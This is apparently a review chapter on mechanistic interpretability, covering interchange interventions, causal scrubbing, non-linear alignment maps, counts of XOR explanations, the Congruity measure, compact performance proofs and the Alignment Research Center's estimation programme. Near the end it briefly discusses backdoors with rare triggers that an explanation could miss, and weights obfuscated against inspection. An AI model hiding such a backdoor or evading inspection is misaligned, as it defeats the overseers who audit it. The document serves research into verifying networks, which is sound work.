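$$P^{X \leftarrow s}(b) = N^{L \leftarrow s}(b),$$

where $N$ is the network. Interchange accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the two outputs match. With $n$ inputs there are $n^2$ pairs, so for any realistic network researchers test a sample.

Because the test always involves two inputs, it can't check a trace that makes claims about one run only.

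### Two programs that add three numbers

Suppose a network takes three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs their sum. One program computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. Another computes $T = b + c$ and then $a + T$. The programs are functionally equivalent because they give the same output for all 1,000 inputs.

An investigator has found a location in the network that might hold either $S$ or $T$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), and the source input is (4, 5, 7), for which $S$ is 9 and $T$ is 12. Replacing the intermediate value in the base run with its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12 under the first program and 1 + 12 = 13 under the second. If the network outputs 12 after the same swap, the location behaves like $S$; if it outputs 13, it behaves like $T$. An output of 16, the sum of the source digits, would suggest that the location carries the whole input or the finished answer.

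Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduce their method with this addition task, using (4, 5, 6) as the source. Both programs then give 12 (9 + 3 and 1 + 11), so the example illustrates the procedure but can't separate them. In general, for a source $(a', b', c')$, the first program gives $a' + b' + c$ and the second gives $a + b' + c'$. These are equal only when $a' - a = c' - c$, which happens for 6.7 per cent of all pairs of inputs, so a few random pairs are enough to tell the programs apart.

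A failed test doesn't show that the network lacks $S$, because $S$ might be somewhere other than the location tested. The investigator has to search over locations, and each additional location tested raises the chance that one passes by accident.

Interventions can also expose an incomplete program more readily than ordinary inputs do. For the five-letter network described earlier, a plain majority count with no exception for strings that open with "bb" gives the right output on 31 of the 32 strings, or 96.9 per cent. An interchange test copies the share of a's from a source string into a base string. The program follows the copied share, but the network returns "b" whenever the base opens with "bb". They disagree when the base opens with "bb" (a quarter of strings) and the source has mostly a's (half of strings), so interchange accuracy is 87.5 per cent. It is lower because an eighth of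 the swaps combine an opening "bb" with a majority of a's, while only one of the 32 strings has both.

Even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network meets the definition, because it compares only final outputs. Suppose the location holds $a + b$, but the program's matching variable holds the pair $(a, b)$, and the program adds the two digits in a later step. Every swap still produces the output this program would give. However, the location has the same activations for (4, 5) and (3, 6), so no function could translate them into the right pair in both cases.

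### From arithmetic to trained language models

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are related. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". The generator that produced the sentences works out the answer by combining phrases step by step up a tree, which gave them a candidate program in advance. A classifier based on the language model BERT reached 88 per cent accuracy on the hardest version of the task, and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46 per cent.

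The researchers tested simplified programs that each compute the relation between one pair of matching phrases and use it to reach the answer. They searched the layers of a BERT-based network and an LSTM for locations that behaved like these relations. The BERT-based network partly implemented the tree structure, but the LSTM did not.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reverses the procedure. It trains a network until interchange interventions have the effects that a chosen program predicts, so that the network acquires the program's causal structure. The investigator chooses the program and the alignment before training, but has to find both for a network that somebody else has trained.

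### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It also starts from a program and a claim about where the program's variables are in the network. But the replacement activations come from an input on which the variable has the *same* value as on the base input. If the claim is right, the swap leaves the output unchanged.

In the addition network, $S$ is 3 for both the base input (1, 2, 3) and the input (0, 3, 8). Copying the location's activations from the second run into the first should leave the output at 6 if the location holds $S$. If it holds $T$, the output becomes 1 + 11 = 12.

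The two tests also treat the rest of the network differently. A basic interchange intervention leaves everything outside the chosen location running on the base input. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations of the parts that the hypothesis omits with activations from randomly chosen inputs, throughout the network at once. Its score is the proportion of the network's normal performance that remains. A high score is therefore also evidence that the omitted parts don't matter for this behaviour.

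For the plain majority program, scrubbing would set the network's "bb" flag to its value on a random string. The flag would be on a quarter of the time, often for strings with mostly a's, and the network would then match its original output about 86 per cent of the time. The mismatches show that the program omits something that affects the network's output.

Causal scrubbing is much less useful for testing a hypothesis that claims too much. If, under the hypothesis, every detail of the input matters everywhere, the only permitted replacement is an identical run, and the score is perfect. A good score is informative only if the hypothesis allowed much of the network to change. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues translate causal scrubbing and many other methods into the language of causal abstraction, so the difficulties with alignment maps affect many methods besides interchange interventions.

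### How a map can make any program fit

The definition so far gives each variable its own neurons, but real networks seldom work that way. Researchers therefore rewrite a layer's activations $h$ in new coordinates before making a swap. Using an invertible function $\phi$, they compute $\phi(h)$ for the base and the source, copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations.

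Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, uses a linear $\phi$ that rotates the activation space. It trains $\phi$ to maximize interchange accuracy while keeping the network's weights fixed. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is nearly empty. Any program for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

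- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each program variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
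- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues defend the second assumption by proving that transformers with random initial weights satisfy it almost surely, if we ignore rounding error. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to make every token the top choice, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

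The addition network illustrates the proof. Suppose the network computes $S$, and we want it to pass as computing $T$. We first choose new coordinates for a layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because the inputs are countable, so each can be assigned a different real number. On the input (1, 2, 3), every coordinate then holds a code for "123". Any variable of any program can then be calculated from any coordinate, because the coordinate identifies the input and the input determines the variable.

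Next, we replace the coordinate assigned to $T$ with its value from the source (4, 5, 7). The layer now holds the code "457" in one coordinate and "123" in the others, a combination that no input produces. We are free to choose which activations $\phi^{-1}$ maps this combination to. The second program predicts 13, so we choose activations from which the rest of the network outputs 13. If we had chosen activations that lead to 12, the first program would have passed instead. With 1,000 inputs there are 999,000 mixed combinations of this kind, and because activations are real-valued, there is an unused point for each.

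The map is a huge lookup table that contains the program's predictions. Under the fifth assumption, the theorem covers every program whose outputs match the network's, and these are the programs that outputs alone can't tell apart. So if the maps are unrestricted, interventions add nothing to a test of functional equivalence.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared maps that left the neurons as they were, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from small invertible networks. In the first task, a network received four vectors and had to report whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matched the answer to "are the last two equal?". With linear maps, the programs that compute one or both of these equalities fitted early layers well and the third layer much worse. With non-linear maps, they fitted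 every layer nearly perfectly. Whether the network appears to have finished using those variables by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached more than 80 per cent interchange accuracy.

One program, which stores the first vector and computes the answer from it in a single step, didn't fit. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their non-linear maps were too small for it. That is plausible given the theorem, but it means that trained maps don't achieve everything the theorem allows.

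The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The program has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet with non-linear maps, the program fitted models of every size perfectly while their weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but with the most complex map, the program fitted it almost perfectly at every step tested. The theorem does not guarantee these fits, because the models did not meet its fifth assumption.

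When Sutter and colleagues then trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. This suggests the map had memorised facts about particular names. However, the maps in the main experiments had generalised to new sentences, so an ordinary held-out test set doesn't reliably detect such memorisation.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

The triviality result depends on extravagant maps, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) find a similar problem without them in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". The network was small enough for them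 to enumerate candidate explanations and count how many passed the field's usual tests.

Méloux and colleagues followed two common research strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. They ran every subset of the network's neurons and connections as a network of its own, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

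The other strategy begins with a program and searches for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 XOR formulas of suitable depth as candidate programs. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each program. The usual criteria therefore did not identify a unique program or a unique location for it in the network.

| Experiment | Explanations starting from circuits | Explanations starting from programs |
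|---|---|---|
| One XOR network, three neurons per hidden layer | 45,543 | 159, from only two programs |
| Median over networks with two neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median over networks with five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The number of explanations rose steeply as the network got wider, although Méloux and colleagues counted only the sparser circuits in these later experiments. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal alignment. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

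They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which were small enough to search fully. These layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

These counts depend partly on what counts as a conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same program in different neurons, which many biologists would find less serious than a disagreement about the program. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so there are only 16 base-source pairs at the level of the program, compared with a million for the addition task. A test with so few possible outcomes is easy to pass, and the drop in the number of explanations as tasks were added is consistent with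 this. But the number increased steeply with network width, which suggests that the problem could be worse in large models. Anyone who thinks it disappears at scale needs to show why.

### What would make the tests stricter

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, since a rotation can't act as a lookup table. In the Pythia experiment, interchange accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, as we would expect of a test that measures something in the model. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. A linear test will miss a variable stored in a non-linear form, and researchers can't use it to find out whether storage is linear.

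How much a test misses by using only linear maps depends on how common non-linear variables are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear "onion" form, but states that nobody knows of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite Engels and colleagues' finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle as evidence of non-linear encoding. The dispute is partly about the word "non-linear", because a linear map can still isolate the plane in which the circle lies and swap the whole plane. Linear maps therefore seem a reasonable default for language models, although a failed linear test does not prove that the program is absent.

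Linear maps don't guarantee a unique explanation, though. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations, and still found 159 alignments. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself supply part of the answer.

Another option is to penalise complex maps rather than forbid them. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice, since a complex probe can learn the property it is meant to detect. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one. Preferring the sparsest circuit has a similar weakness. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different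 explanation.

Requiring the map to work on new kinds of input would look more promising to me than either penalty if we didn't also have to decide which inputs are new enough.

One map passed on new sentences but failed when tested with the separate sets of names. A map that passes with new names might still fail with a new sentence structure.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest returning to the full definition of causal abstraction, which interchange accuracy only partly implements. An explanation would then have to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Few existing explanations would meet this standard, or that of the complete path from input to output that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

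The remaining reply is to drop the requirement that an explanation be unique. A pragmatist may accept an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if other explanations do so too. This position is coherent, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim to have found *the* algorithm that a network runs.

All these difficulties arise when the investigator has to search for the map, and a network compiled by Tracr requires no search. When a program is extracted from an ordinarily trained transformer, the kinds of map the investigator allowed are part of the evidence for whether the transformer implements the program.

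### Comparing two networks without interpreting either

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) addresses the more modest question of whether two networks share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to state what it is. If a small model and a large one are equivalent in this sense, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to the large one.

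An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow for degrees, Sun and Toneva define the distance between interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$ as

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\mathrm{Impl}(A_1), \mathrm{Impl}(A_2)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Impl}(A)$ is the set of implementations of $A$, and $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any member of either set to the other set.

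Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples them:

1. Take networks $h_1$ and $h_2$. Alter parts of $h_1$ that don't affect the behaviour in question, which produces a variant $h_1^*$ with the same interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation converts the hidden activations of $h_1$ into those of $h_1^*$, and the reverse. Do the same for $h_1$ and $h_2$.
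3. Score 1 if $h_1$ is at least as close to its own variant as to $h_2$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat with the roles of the networks exchanged, and add the two scores.
5. After $n$ rounds with a total score of $s$, report $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the networks share an interpretation, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. Each comparison then comes out as 1 about half the time, so $s/n$ and Congruity are both close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, $s/n$ is 2 and Congruity is 0.

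Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on transformers whose programs they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They produced 100 transformers for each program, with different architectures and weights, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between transformers with different sorting programs and 0.01 between those that sorted and those that counted, so it also reflected how similar the programs were.

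They then tested pretrained models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and it is unclear why. The agreement with the earlier studies is encouraging, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, and this experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of a difference in algorithm.

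The last experiment compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its identification of parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Sun and Toneva had expected the higher values, because those tokens depend mostly on grammar.

Their theorems connect similar activations with similar interpretations in both directions, but the guarantee weakens as an interpretation becomes vaguer and allows more varied implementations. Sun and Toneva, citing the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, note that if alignment maps were unrestricted, every network would implement every interpretation and the comparison would be meaningless. In practice, the investigator restricts the comparison by choosing which alterations count as harmless, and this choice also sets the level of detail at which the two networks are compared. If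 the score is high, an explanation of one network may carry over to the other, but someone still has to find that explanation.

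## Explanations judged by the proofs and estimates they support

Running a network on every possible input would settle any question about its outputs without an explanation, but networks of practical interest have far too many inputs for this. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by how much computation it saves in establishing a fact about the network, such as its accuracy, compared with running the network on every input.

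A computer can use such an explanation even if no person can read it. This conflicts with Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition, which requires an algorithm that humans can understand.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to 151 small transformers that they trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

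The researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention score that depends on position, accuracy barely changed.

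Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to any network with this architecture, never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. The guarantee therefore holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the network, but the guaranteed accuracy will then be low. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

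The brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy.

A shorter proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. In the sequence (12, 50, 31, 7), for example, the head has to find 50, and the distractors are 12 and 31. Because the head averages, the two distractors together can't do more harm than the worse of them alone. So if the network is right on the simpler sequences (12, 50, 12, 7) and (31, 50, 31, 7), it is also right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check sequences made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, assuming the least favourable order for each combination. The number of combinations is on the order of $64^3$ rather than $64^4$, and Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

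The sub-cubic proofs also use what the head has learned. Attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on which number comes last, so all distractors well below the maximum behave similarly. The researchers treat these distractors as one group and assume that the head copies the most harmful one. The number of cases then scales with $64^2$.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
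|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of the $2^{24}$ sequences. Across the 102 proof strategies Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

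The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening it by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. Most of the first reduction in length comes from the averaging argument, which holds for any transformer of this type, whatever it has learned. Proof length is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone knows about the learned algorithm.

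### Why unexplained parts loosen the bound

No explanation accounts for every parameter in a trained network. In these transformers, the table of attention scores consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger input numbers get higher scores. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the remainder looks like noise. In a causal test, an investigator can replace this remainder with its values on random inputs. But a proof has to hold for any values the remainder could take, so Gross and colleagues assume the most damaging ones possible.

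These worst cases add up quickly. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each move an output score up or down by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, the total shift will typically be about 0.1, but without information about the directions, a proof must allow for a shift of 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the product by its main pattern leaves a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

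More knowledge can recover some of the loss. If researchers find the worst case for two parts of a network separately, they may assume a different largest number for each, although a real input has only one. The sub-cubic proof reduces this mismatch by separating the average effect of one part from its small variations. Without this step, the proof was about as long, but the guarantee was only 34.9 per cent.

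For a fixed type of proof, the guarantee also tended to be higher in networks that the explanation fitted better, meaning those whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern. This is good evidence that the tightness of a bound partly measures the explanation's faithfulness. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, worst-case proofs about deep networks could be useless even when the explanations behind them are good.

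### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have also used compact proofs to compare the two mechanisms that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues proposed for the same task. The network receives two elements of a group and must return their product. In the group $S_5$, the elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the product of two rearrangements is the rearrangement you get by doing one after the other.

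According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the result with every possible answer. According to Stander and colleagues, each neuron deals with a class of rearrangements called a coset, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. If the product lies outside the coset, the neuron raises the scores of the answers that are also outside the coset.

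Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai and colleagues' account and the coset account both fit the individual neurons, but that neither explains how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the network multiplies the matrices, and the coset account is compatible with many sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

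In the new explanation, the matrices move a small set of points onto one another. For rearrangements of four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five objects, five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of points. With five points, the neurons for all 25 pairs together produce a score that is highest for the correct product.

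To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and computes a guaranteed accuracy:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong answer in the idealised network. Because of the network's symmetry, a single run gives this margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
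3. It computes a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts a pair as correct if the margin is larger than this limit.

They applied the method to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, compared with 0.75 seconds using the new explanation. The new explanation gave a guarantee near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest, with an average of 50.4 per cent. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network.

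Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that many didn't follow the new explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a direction varied between pairs when it should have been constant. All the networks had the properties that the two earlier papers had observed in single neurons, so checking for those properties would not have revealed these defects. For the 55 networks without the defects, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

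Causal interventions had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had used them to support the coset explanation, but Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation couldn't hold and got results in the same direction.

A guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset explanation, though. Wu and colleagues had to write the proof themselves, making worst-case assumptions wherever the explanation left something open, and they admit that some of these may have been too harsh. The comparison therefore partly measures how well each explanation suits one team's proof technique.

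Their explanation has some support that doesn't depend on the proofs. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another. The smallest set of points has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete mechanism needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one. This would explain why networks learn the rare one less often.

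### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of what typically happens might replace worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has been trying to develop such estimates for several years. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from the common mathematical habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

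For example, we might want to know how often the five-letter network overrides a majority of a's. A quarter of all strings start with "bb", and half have mostly a's. If the two were independent, both would hold for an eighth of strings, or four out of 32. But a string that starts with "bb" has mostly a's only if its other three letters are all a's. The chance of that is an eighth, so the estimate falls to $1/4 \times 1/8 = 1/32$, which is exactly right.

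A new consideration can overturn a heuristic argument, whereas a valid proof stays valid. This makes it hard to say which heuristic arguments are good. Someone could inflate an estimate, for instance, by mentioning only the dependencies that raise it. The main open problem for Christiano and colleagues is to find a general method of estimation that accepts sensible arguments but not spurious ones.

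### Whether every striking property has a reason

An estimate that presumes independence will be wrong if the network contains relevant structure that nobody has pointed out. The approach therefore relies on such structure having a short description. The Center expects one to exist because of a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of $\pi$ instead of 10, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

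The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, arrangements of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit takes and returns $3n$ bits. The striking property is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending the same way. We would therefore expect about a thousand of these inputs to produce outputs ending in ten zeros, and the chance that none do is roughly $e^{-1024}$. Still, a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns every input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

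According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking algorithm $V$ that reads a circuit and a string $\pi$, which serves as the explanation, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, $V$ accepts some $\pi$ whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, $V$ accepts no $\pi$ at all.

If the 99 were 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open question about whether certain claims always have short proofs. The weaker version lets $V$ accept a few circuits that lack the property, so an accepted $\pi$ is evidence that a circuit has the property but does not prove it.

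The principle doesn't cover every coincidence. Hilton, a researcher at the Center, gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1 per cent chance of being true. There are about a thousand of them, so around ten should be true for no reason.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't settle it. The conjecture also guarantees less than the Center wants, because, as the Center concedes, $V$ might accept strings that don't have a natural interpretation as descriptions of a circuit's structure. Reversible circuits are also very different from trained networks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a closer test case, wide neural networks whose activation functions average to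 zero, which makes their outputs nearly independent.

### Estimating a network's average output from its weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by $N$. The principle is that every network has an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the weights, that lets a "mechanistic" algorithm achieve an error at least as low in about the same computing time. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

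The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic" here. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that an algorithm should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes $n$-bit inputs, a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it then returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm should give $100/2^n$, because it has no reason to change its estimate of 0 for the untested inputs. If it is given an explanation of why the network always returns 1, it can answer 1.

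If the algorithm had to answer only one question, $\pi$ could simply contain the correct average. The Center's final version of the principle therefore requires the algorithm to answer questions chosen at random from a large family, using the same $\pi$ for all of them.

The most important result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm estimates a network's mean output without running the network on any input. It starts with summary statistics of the input distribution, called cumulants, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them, ending with the mean of the output. Cumulants include the mean of each neuron and the covariance of each pair, and the higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution.

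For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, Wu and colleagues prove that the computation the method needs grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. For sampling, it grows as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

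The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, such as an output exceeding a high threshold. It used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples, and its relative error stayed below 30 per cent even for events 100 times rarer than those samples would be likely to include. This matters for safety because a network's worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test.

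But untrained weights contain no learned structure to explain, so $\pi$ is empty. The result therefore supports the estimation method, but not yet the claim that trained networks have suitable explanations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post about the result, compares it to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the inductive step, handling trained networks, will be much harder. One idea is for $\pi$ to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw.

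The Center does not yet have a worked example of turning structure into such advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the organisation doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The contest in the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes and also concerns random networks.

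A network's finished weights may not be enough to find the explanation. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond its input-output behaviour. The same would apply to a network's weights. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it appears. This would not help an investigator who receives only the finished network.

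### Whether a bound or an estimate gives understanding

Someone could know that a network is right on at least 95 per cent of its inputs without knowing how it works. Checking every input by brute force gives the best possible bound on accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A bound explains nothing under philosophers' accounts of mechanism, because it doesn't identify the network's parts or the steps it carries out.

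Gross and colleagues can reply that the bound is only a score for the explanation used in the proof. A good score requires a tight bound from a short proof, which brute force doesn't provide. This reply is convincing for the group networks, where trying to prove bounds exposed gaps in earlier descriptions of the neurons. It is less convincing when the score is low, because a largely correct explanation may leave open one detail that makes the worst-case bound loose.

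An explanation can support a guarantee of 99.9 per cent accuracy and still omit a backdoor whose trigger appears in fewer than one input in a thousand. To rule out the backdoor, researchers would need to specify the worrying behaviour formally and bound it over a set of inputs in which the trigger is common enough to matter.

The reply doesn't help in the same way if the explanation is an unreadable string as long as the weights. Even if an algorithm could use the string to estimate the risk of a disaster, no person would understand the network any better. The Center accepts this because it wants explanations for formally specified safety tasks and doubts that people will be able to understand all the structures that matter. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, such a string could still qualify if using it counts as using knowledge of mechanisms to reach a practical goal.

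The label "backdoored" does badly even by this standard, because it gives a proof-checking program nothing to build an idealised network from. The program would have to check every input instead. A decompiled program could supply the idealised network, but someone would still have to show how much the real network can differ from it.

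## Recovering programs from networks built to contain them

Researchers can test a decompiler on Tracr-compiled networks by giving it only the weights and comparing its answer with the program the weights came from. *TracrBench*, which uses language models to create more of these test networks, describes the lack of known answers for ordinary networks as an obstacle to evaluating interpretability methods.

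A programmer could decompile a Tracr network without machine learning. Tracr assembles every network from a fixed library of blocks, so hand-written rules could recognise each block. Baker considered this, but expected such rules to be of little use on networks that Tracr hadn't compiled, so he trained a meta-model, hoping that it would generalise to more realistic networks. Its score on compiled networks therefore matters less than how it performed when he made the networks less artificial.

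### Generating programs and turning weights into tokens

A meta-model needs hundreds of thousands of examples, too many to write by hand, so Baker generated programs at random. His generator starts with the built-in variables `tokens` and `indices`. It picks an operation, fills its arguments with existing variables of the right type, and adds the result to the list of variables. After enough repetitions, it takes the variable at the end of the longest chain of operations as the output and deletes every line that doesn't contribute to it.

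Besides `select` and `aggregate`, the programs use three operations. *Selector width* counts how many positions a `select` picks out, *map* applies a function to one variable, and *sequence map* combines two variables.

Generating a program took about 10 milliseconds. Compiling it usually took about 0.2 seconds, but some compilations never finished, so Baker stopped the slow ones.

Each line of a program becomes five tokens: the operation, up to three arguments and the name of the variable that stores the result. Filler tokens occupy any unused argument slots. A program's lines can often be written in several orders, so Baker sorted them by how many steps separate them from the input and broke ties alphabetically. To check this format, he trained a separate network to compress programs and reproduce them. It was 94 per cent accurate, so the format was probably not the main obstacle.

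Baker cut each weight matrix into blocks of up to 512 numbers and labelled each block with the type of matrix it came from. The meta-model reads all the blocks and then outputs the whole program at once. It has the same architecture as the language model GPT-2, but he trained it from scratch.

### Compiled, compressed and "natural" networks

Baker trained meta-models on three kinds of network. The first was Tracr's direct output, whose weights are mostly zeros.

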